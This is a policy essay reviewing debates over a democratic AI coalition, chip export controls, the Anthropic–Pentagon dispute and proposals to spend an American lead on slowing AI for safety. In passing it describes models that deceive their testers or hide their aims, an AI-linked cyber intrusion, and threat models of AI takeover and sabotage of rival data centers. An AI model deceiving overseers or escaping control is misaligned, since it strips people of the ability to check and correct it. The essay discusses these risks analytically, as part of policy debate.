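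To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. Amodei would start with democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Ideally he would like the whole world to join, but he thinks that even if it didn't, the coalition would leave democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the remaining repressive regimes.

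This version is less demanding than the 2024 one in some ways. It drops the "eternal 1991", replaces military superiority with mutual defence, and no longer requires members to support promoting democracy abroad. But its condition on repression is strict. A one-party state would have to change substantially to meet it, since it would have to let courts stop its autonomous weapons and give up using AI to monitor its critics.

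The stakes are at least as high as before. Amodei now compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. That makes it more urgent to know whether the coalition could exist, whether its rivals would accept its terms, and whether its members could be trusted with the power they would gain.

### Whether democracies would join

The United States could not carry out this strategy alone because it depends on other countries to make advanced chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the materials. If the Dutch or Japanese governments stopped cooperating, China could get around American export controls by buying from companies in those countries.

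American policy has given these governments reasons for doubt. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on almost all of America's trading partners, including allies. In January 2026 he threatened further tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. He withdrew the threat within days, but a Dutch minister deciding whether to forgo ASML's sales to China for the sake of the alliance would probably remember it.

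Many governments now try to depend less on any foreign power. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) call strategic autonomy "the organizing principle of our geopolitical moment". For most countries, they write, it means reducing their dependencies and keeping freedom of action. That makes Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits less attractive, because a country that relies on the coalition's AI becomes more dependent. India or France might prefer a worse model of its own to a better one that Washington could switch off.

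In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known together as the Five Eyes, jointly warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months. The US State Department had already placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, as The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reports. Allied governments thus had good reason to want the best AI for their defence, but they depended on US export decisions to get it.

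The nearest thing to Amodei's coalition so far is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined early. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined in January 2026. Their capital, energy and space for data centers evidently mattered more than their form of government. Aschenbrenner had warned against building AGI data centers in Middle Eastern autocracies. Pax Silica also may not achieve much. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, which favours the project, warns that it could weaken faith in American leadership if its main projects never get built.

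Dubach, checking Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026, found that democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition and that export controls had loosened. Allies may well cooperate on cyberdefence and mineral supplies, where each gains something whatever the others do. But the entente requires them to give up trade with China for years and to trust that the United States will share its most powerful technology afterwards, and there is little sign of that kind of trust.

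#### The argument that a democratic club is too narrow

Even a willing coalition might have the wrong members. Jordan Ryan makes this case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a peacebuilding research body. Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding safety tests but thinks the international half of the June proposal ignores the dangers described in the first half. A pathogen designed with AI would kill people whatever their government's politics, and an AI that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders.

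Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy. Inspectors have to go where the dangerous systems are, and countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. A coalition of friendly countries is poorly placed to provide either. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were meant for rivals as well as allies. Developing countries, many of which have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, appear in Amodei's proposal only as recipients of benefits.

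Ryan wants the UN General Assembly, rather than a coalition of states, to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI capabilities. The most exposed countries would help set the testing standards, and arms-control experts would design inspections that rivals could accept. A body broader than any one coalition would then have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

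Ryan's point about verification is hard to answer. China is the main country outside the coalition that could build powerful AI, so a safety system without China leaves out the laboratories Amodei worries about most. Ryan concedes that inspections are difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons, and years of negotiation produced no agreement. He takes the difficulty as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to expect failure, especially because AI models are easier to copy and hide than most weapons.

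The nuclear precedent also supports Amodei a little more than Ryan allows. Western countries kept their alliances throughout the Cold War, and a small group of nuclear suppliers agreed on what not to export. These closed groups existed alongside the universal treaty. Zelikow and colleagues propose a similar combination, with a core of allies for defence and a broader organisation for shared dangers.

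A coalition could also choose members by their conduct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing countries to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. China could qualify by regulating its laboratories properly, even without holding elections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by putting the United States and China at the head of the same coalition, which would limit the scale of AI training until it was safe to continue. Both proposals give priority to preventing loss of control. Neither does much for people living under a repressive government that follows the safety rules, although concern for them is half the reason for the entente.

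### Whether rivals would take the bargain

The political analyst Anders Corr gives the most hopeful reading of the strategy in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025). In his account, China would first receive AI-enhanced goods and services, but only if it stopped its aggression toward Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, so that people in China could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr thinks Beijing might lift censorship voluntarily if the benefits were good enough.

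Corr admits that this may sound unlikely. It depends on democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and on that AI being extraordinary. He describes one that knows a million times more than all of today's science, which some people expected within five years. He reasons that democracies could then offer so much that peace and reform would be little to ask in return. He wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force to develop the strategy and implement it within months.

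China might gain enormously from the bargain, but the leaders of its Communist Party would not consider the terms modest, because they would be accepting a technology whose suppliers openly intend to use it against their rule. Chinese officials can read what Amodei writes about giving dissidents AI that dictators are "powerless to block or censor". They can also read his January 2026 essay, which goes further and says that democratic intelligence services should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

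To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leaders value staying in power at 100 points, staying in power with the benefits of powerful AI at 150, and losing power at zero. If they think they have a 95% chance of staying in power after refusing the bargain, refusal is worth 95 points. Accepting is then better only if their chance of staying in power with free information and an AI Popović in every pocket is above about 63%. If the coalition's military superiority reduces their chance outside the bargain to 60%, refusal is worth only 60 points, and accepting is better as long as their chance inside it is above 40%.

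The stick therefore makes the bargain more attractive, but it also gives the leaders a third choice, to attack the coalition's AI before the coalition becomes that strong. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang examine this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They reject what they call the monopoly strategy, in which one project seeks sole control of advanced AI, because it risks "prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". Schmidt, a former head of Google, had co-written the Hoover plan for a democratic coalition three months earlier.

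Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to deter one another through sabotage. A government that saw another country approaching a monopoly could spy on the project, then ruin its training runs with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. Large data centers are hard to hide and expensive to defend. They argue that no major power will openly bid for dominance if it knows the others can sabotage its projects. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and would combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

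Their theory also has weaknesses. Governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a monopoly, and a failed cyberattack might only speed up the race. But even if sabotage does not produce stable deterrence, the incentive to try it is a serious problem for the entente. The danger is greatest after the coalition has announced its aims and before it is strong enough to enforce them.

The order of the steps makes this worse, because China would lose access to chips immediately and face AI-enabled weapons before it saw any benefit. In Aschenbrenner's version, according to *AGI as National Security*, civilian uses of superintelligence come only after an initial period devoted to national security. Until then, China would have only promises from a government that was trying to weaken it. When the time came to keep those promises, China would be unable to enforce them because it would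 already have given up competing.

To reduce the danger, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) recommends that the United States take visible steps to show that it will not use powerful AI to "trample" its adversaries. It argues that keeping the ability to do so is not worth the risk of a preventive war. A credible promise would also make Corr's first stage much easier for Chinese leaders to accept. They might well agree to peace with Taiwan in exchange for cures and growth if they expected to stay in power.

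China's rulers would be less willing to accept Amodei's second stage, and a promise not to undermine them would rule it out. The coalition has to choose how much to ask for. A bargain limited to foreign policy might prevent a war, but would leave more than a billion people under a government that AI had made harder to remove. Insisting on free information as well might help those people, but would make the government much more likely to refuse or attack. Amodei's June 2026 proposal makes membership conditional on giving up AI-powered repression, so it still includes the demand that China's rulers have most reason to refuse.

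### Whether the winners would stay democratic

The strategy gives the world's strongest AI to a few democratic governments and the companies that supply them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) objects that a decisive military advantage over other states would also be an advantage over one's own country. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, could stage a coup with a much better chance of success. The race with China, which is meant to protect democracy, could therefore end it in the United States.

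Aschenbrenner relies on existing institutions to prevent this. "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years," he writes (quoted in Dubach). They have survived a civil war and nuclear weapons, so their record deserves some weight. But they worked partly because soldiers, officials and police could refuse an illegal order, and AI could replace those people in a democracy as easily as in an autocracy.

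Amodei is more worried that democracies could misuse AI themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack the body. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder reports that he considers domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda completely illegitimate. He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies might need them to defend themselves.

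The rule is hard to apply because tools built for defense can also be used for domestic repression. A drone swarm built to defend Taiwan could patrol an American city after a change of software, and a model that finds Chinese spies in millions of messages could also find critics of the president. In June 2026 Amodei proposed laws to separate these uses. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an "off switch" held by judges, and nobody could use the weapons inside the United States. Government agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's.

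#### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By then the US government had tested the rule on Amodei's company. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree.

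Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night, which it said contained similar limits.

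Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of some military work but free to sell to the rest of the government.

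The Pentagon made an argument that supporters of democracy should take seriously. It said that it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, that the law already limited what it could do, and that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Amodei was not elected, and if AI companies could veto military operations, that power would be unaccountable too. Amodei himself writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

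He answers that the law has not caught up. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing that it would need a warrant to collect itself, and AI could assemble millions of such records into a profile of every citizen. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. Anthropic's refusal showed that a supplier may insist on limits even if it loses a large customer, and the San Francisco court showed that a judge may protect that supplier. But the Pentagon could turn to another supplier within hours, so one company's contract is a weak safeguard unless every other company insists on the same terms.

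The dispute also made the division between democracies and autocracies look less clear than the strategy requires. Current Affairs, in a hostile essay on Amodei, calls it "shockingly simplistic" to divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and accuses him of arming an American president who had just invaded another country. This criticism overlooks real differences. Anthropic could criticise the Pentagon in public, sue it and win a ruling against it, while a Chinese company that tried the same with the People's Liberation Army would have little chance of succeeding. But the coalition would give its leading member more power over everyone, including its own citizens, and would rely on that member's laws to restrain it.

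Under those laws, the United States would not yet qualify to join the coalition it is supposed to lead. Amodei wants every member to have safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States, and in June 2026 he was still asking Congress to ban the domestic use of autonomous weapons and to stop the government from buying personal data in bulk.

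## Using a lead to buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei think a large lead would ease the conflict between speed and safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and still finish first. Its buffer is the part of the lead it can give up this way. If American companies were a year ahead of China, they could spend eight months finding out why their newest model deceived its testers and still be four months ahead when they resumed.

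### The healthy lead and the buffer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead, which he calls a "healthy lead". He writes that its holder could "cash in" parts of it to get safety right, for instance by doing extra alignment work while AI is rapidly improving itself.

Amodei made a similar proposal in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he relied more on slowing autocracies down. He thought democracies could delay autocracies' powerful AI by a few years by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. American companies would also have to stop racing one another, so he wanted common standards and regulation.

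Opponents of American AI safety laws often say that China will jump ahead if the United States holds itself back. Amodei had already called that argument "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk. He wants the buffer so that the United States can adopt safety laws and still keep its lead.

A buffer only helps if companies use the time for safety work. A company that postpones a model for three months and spends that time making it better at programming has given up part of its lead without reducing any risk. Neither author says how a government would prevent this, though Amodei later proposed putting outside inspectors in the companies.

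### The case for denying China chips

In January 2025, Amodei set out his case for export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek's cheap new model had led many commentators to conclude that the controls had failed. Amodei answered that the model was about what he would have expected. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability roughly fourfold each year. DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old, at a cost not far from this trend.

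Amodei argued that cheaper training makes chips more important. A smarter model is worth so much that companies spend as much as before, or more, on training a stronger one, so whoever has the most chips still gets the best model.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could buy millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of it to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips, some of them smuggled, but he thought that while a country could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, it would find it hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

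Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, extends the argument with two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it leaves the controls as they are or loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

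In Anthropic's account, Chinese developers stay close despite this shortage because they get around the rules in several ways:

- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.
- **Renting.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law covers the sale of chips but not their use from a distance.
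- **Distillation.** Developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, collect the models' answers and train their own models to imitate them.

Anthropic wants the US government to act against all of these. Like Aschenbrenner, it argues that a close race makes safety harder, and it adds that governments in such a race would hesitate to regulate. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, according to the paper. But in its favourable scenario the American lead "is growing", and Anthropic gives no figure for how much of that lead democracies should give up. If they only ever extend the lead, it gives them no extra time for safety.

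### Whether chips still decide who leads

Anthropic wrote in May that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more computing power. But in December its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

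This matters for export controls because a Chinese company that knew Anthropic's methods could probably have trained many of Anthropic's models with chips it already owned. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 32,000 of them would take roughly three months to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reportedly had more chips of that generation in January 2025, though some were weaker versions. Training an AI worker therefore doesn't seem to require the millions of chips in Amodei's forecast, though running large numbers of AI workers may.

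This also makes a slowdown harder to verify. Many proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors watching the largest chip clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that dangerous training might soon fit in clusters nobody is watching. One reply notes that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more.

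Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms because they try many ideas and most fail. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 an hour for each H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Even several such runs would be a small part of that spending, which also covers experiments and serving customers.

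Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how research labour and computing power combine:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

He uses it to argue that AI itself caused less than half of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The formula can also roughly estimate what denying China chips achieves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good researchers and used the same share of their chips for research, China would have about a seventh of the research compute. It would then advance at about 41% of the American speed and fall another seven months behind every year.

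The measured gap has not grown like that. Perhaps the formula overstates the importance of compute, or perhaps, as Anthropic believes, Chinese companies make up the difference with smuggled chips, distillation and published American research. If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes could produce a real buffer, but only if American companies also kept their methods secret. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Kaplan's figures suggest protecting algorithms deserves about as much attention.

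### Amodei's change of view

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as fast. Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, and that chip controls would allow it.

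Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His two reasons were the acceleration caused by recursive self-improvement, which METR later measured at Anthropic, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own internal testing. A company that takes days to recognise that its AI is behind a cyberattack would have trouble stopping a more capable swarm of AIs.

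Amodei says he did not support earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares looking for such behaviour in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the models of 2026 misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" of such work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

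His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products, report incidents, and check that the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and a White House accord with AI companies later that month recommended something similar.

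Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report about Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run, so somebody else has to slow the company down. Karpf also notes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, but his objection about penalties would stand even if Amodei had no financial interest.

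The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. They need their governments' help because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei would limit this slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead over Chinese projects. The third step is to seek agreement with autocracies, as far as each side can check that the other complies. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in the meantime Amodei wants Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

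In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Part 2 of the essay proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators in every leading company. The government could also block training it considered too risky. The most specific new idea is what Amodei calls a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Researchers could use that time to look for hidden aims in the new model before it could pass them on to its successor.

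Amodei still opposes a general pause. In December he said he would support one only if it were a global freeze that included China and that both sides could verify (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

His view has changed less than the two quotations suggest. In January he objected that autocracies would carry on while democracies waited. He has never withdrawn that objection, so he would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. But in January he wanted to create a buffer first, by denying China chips, and then use it. In September he wanted to start using it before the loopholes were closed, because he thought the danger from AI had grown faster than he expected.

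### How large the lead is

Nobody has measured the whole American lead over China. The closest proxies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

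The gap is larger in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in that field in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. America can therefore have a three-month lead in general ability and a lead twice as long in hacking.

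These figures leave out several things that a government would need to know before it spent the lead:

- **Unreleased models.** Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company had its model for three months before release and a Chinese company had its own for one month, a public gap of three months would hide a real gap of five.
- **Closed Chinese models.** Anthropic says Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models to themselves. The real gap could then be smaller than the one between open and closed models.
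- **Computing power.** A country that can run ten million copies of a model has an advantage over one that can run a million copies of an equally good model. Test scores do not reflect this.
- **The choice of test.** Every benchmark belongs to a particular era, argue Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, so a single set of tests can mislead when it compares models from different generations.

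The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developers released its weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. If a new Chinese model had come out on 4 December, the figure could have fallen by weeks overnight. A government that based a slowdown on the latest measurement would have to keep changing the slowdown's length.

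### Subtracting a delay from a lead

Using a lead to buy time for safety leaves little room for error in estimating that lead. Suppose the United States believes it is nine months ahead and agrees to a six-month delay, expecting to have three months left. If its real lead was only five months, it finishes the delay a month behind.

Theft could also erase the lead. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If China stole the best American model's weights at the end of the delay, it would catch up. If it stole them at the beginning and kept working while American companies waited, it could be as much as six months ahead by the end.

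| Actual lead | Delay | What goes wrong | Lead after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | Nothing | 3 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | The leader thought it was 9 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 9 months | 6 months | A rival steals the weights at the end | None |
| 9 months | 6 months | A rival steals the weights at the start | Up to 6 months behind |

A delay can be a slowdown rather than a complete stop. Companies that worked at half speed for a year would give up the same six months, but their safety researchers would have a whole year to work. This is close to what Amodei means by pacing. However, a slowdown leaves more time for a theft or for a rival to make an unexpected discovery.

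Amodei proposes a wait much shorter than six months, but the measured gap is also much shorter than that. With Raschka's figure of 93 days, a 60-day wait would leave the United States a lead of 33 days, and a 90-day wait would leave three days. With Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity, the United States would keep a lead of three to five months.

The wait probably sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with their older models. If they worked at half their usual speed, they would lose 45 days in a 90-day wait. But the rule would apply again each time a company built a much stronger model. Two such waits in a year would set research back 90 days, almost all of Raschka's gap. Unless China slowed down too, or American companies were otherwise faster, the lead would be gone within about a year.

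The subtraction also ignores the possibility that China would slow down when American companies do. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that foreign developers may depend heavily on the American models they can study and imitate. If two thirds of China's progress came from copying, a six-month halt in new American models would let it catch up by only two months, and a nine-month lead would shrink to seven. American companies could even continue their research in private and publish less. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release builds on American work. If the share is high, American companies could slow down and lose little of their lead.

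The slowdown that Amodei hopes for is longer than any of these leads. He wants an extra year or two for alignment research, while the published gaps are between about three and seven months. Even allowing generously for unreleased models, they would hardly reach two years. Anthropic hopes democracies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be enough, but in September Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm might be possible within 6 to 12 months. If both forecasts are right, most of that lead will come too late, and democracies could get the time he wants only if China slowed down as well.

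### Too much slowing or too little

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for UnHerd, Elliot Leavy (2026) objects that democracies would risk losing the AI race if they slowed down at all. He sees two ways to win: creating the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He argues that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and tests before release would delay the race to superintelligence, and an open-weight model could hardly comply with the plan, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models, he adds. Users downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months, and much of the developing world is starting to build on Chinese AI.

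Leavy's argument about superintelligence is too hasty, because a delay doesn't lose the race if it is shorter than the lead. His argument is stronger when the lead is only about three months and nobody knows its exact size. Amodei's restriction shows that he takes the danger seriously. Leavy is right that restricting open-weight models has a real downside, but the fact that nobody can recall them makes them as useful to a criminal who has removed the safeguards as to a programmer in Nairobi.

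Another criticism is that Amodei's slowdown is too short and ends at the wrong time. He ties its length to China's progress, which has nothing to do with how long alignment takes. If American companies were three months ahead and discovered that their best model was hiding its aims, they might spend those three months looking for the cause without finding it. Their lead would then be gone, and under Amodei's limit they would return to full speed with a model they knew to be deceptive. The limit is also likely to take effect when models are most capable, because the lead runs out as development goes on.

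Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, partly support this worry. They propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let independent auditors check the figures, and move most of it from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They judge a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. If they are right, a three-month delay would do little by itself.

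Amodei could fairly reply that three months of careful work are better than none, and that handing the lead to China would not make anyone's AI safer. But he has not explained how Anthropic's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible fits with a rule that companies should resume when China catches up.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit, tied to safety. Companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models become and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He would measure capability partly by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with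 the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

Even with a perfect measure, companies in democracies might reach a limit just as a Chinese rival was about to overtake them. Pachocki's rule would make them wait, while Amodei's would let them continue. Which rule people should prefer depends on whether they think loss of control or authoritarian supremacy is the greater danger. The buffer was supposed to make this choice unnecessary, but it does so only while it lasts.

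### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

An agreement with China would remove much of the difficulty, since neither side would need to fear that the other was using the delay to catch up. But the first reaction to Amodei's plan was discouraging. Stan reports that Beijing called it a Cold War script within two days of its publication in September. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that a slowdown combined with a ban on chip sales would only preserve the American lead.

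Later that month, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline on which the two governments would report AI incidents to each other. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds this and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, admit inspectors or reveal how its models work, and both gain if a warning arrives in time to stop a swarm of agents from spreading.

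The Cold War is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they signed their first treaties limiting such weapons. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

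An AI hotline would also depend on companies noticing their own accidents and telling their governments. OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own tests, and a warning that late might be useless against a faster swarm. The first real test will come when one country has an embarrassing incident that the other has not yet discovered. If the first country reports it anyway, the second will have some reason to believe what the first says about a slowdown. The second will still need a way to check, because a government that honestly reports its accidents could be hiding a training run.

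## Whether the pairing justifies racing

Critics of the pairing often accuse its authors of encouraging the race they warn about. The accusation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- The pairing gives a country a good reason to race.
- It persuades people to race, whether or not the reason is good.
- It serves companies that want to race anyway.

Any of these could be true without the others. A president can be persuaded even by a weak argument, and a sound argument can also be convenient for the company that makes it. Racing here means developing AI faster than one would without a rival, and accepting less safety work as a result.

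### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente strategy, Max Tegmark considers the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", while Tegmark expects an eternal *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with a machine as Big Brother.

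Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over. They only predict that it won't happen to them, so they disagree with him about how likely it is. He considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies simply keep scaling. One of his reasons is that companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi to keep quiet about his views. This is a good reason to distrust a well-behaved chatbot, but a government can't use it to estimate whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 90%.

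Tegmark proposes "tool AI" as an alternative, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy AGI, or develop versions that might be uncontrollable, until they could quantify the risk, as builders of nuclear reactors must. He thinks the United States and China would both adopt such standards out of self-interest.

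Governments would adopt the standards if AGI were almost certain to escape human control. If there were a fair chance of controlling it, a government might be tempted to skip the standards and build AGI for the advantage it would bring. It has also become harder to distinguish tools from AGI since 2024, because the models that companies sell as tools now help to build their own successors.

### Why enmity makes a race more dangerous

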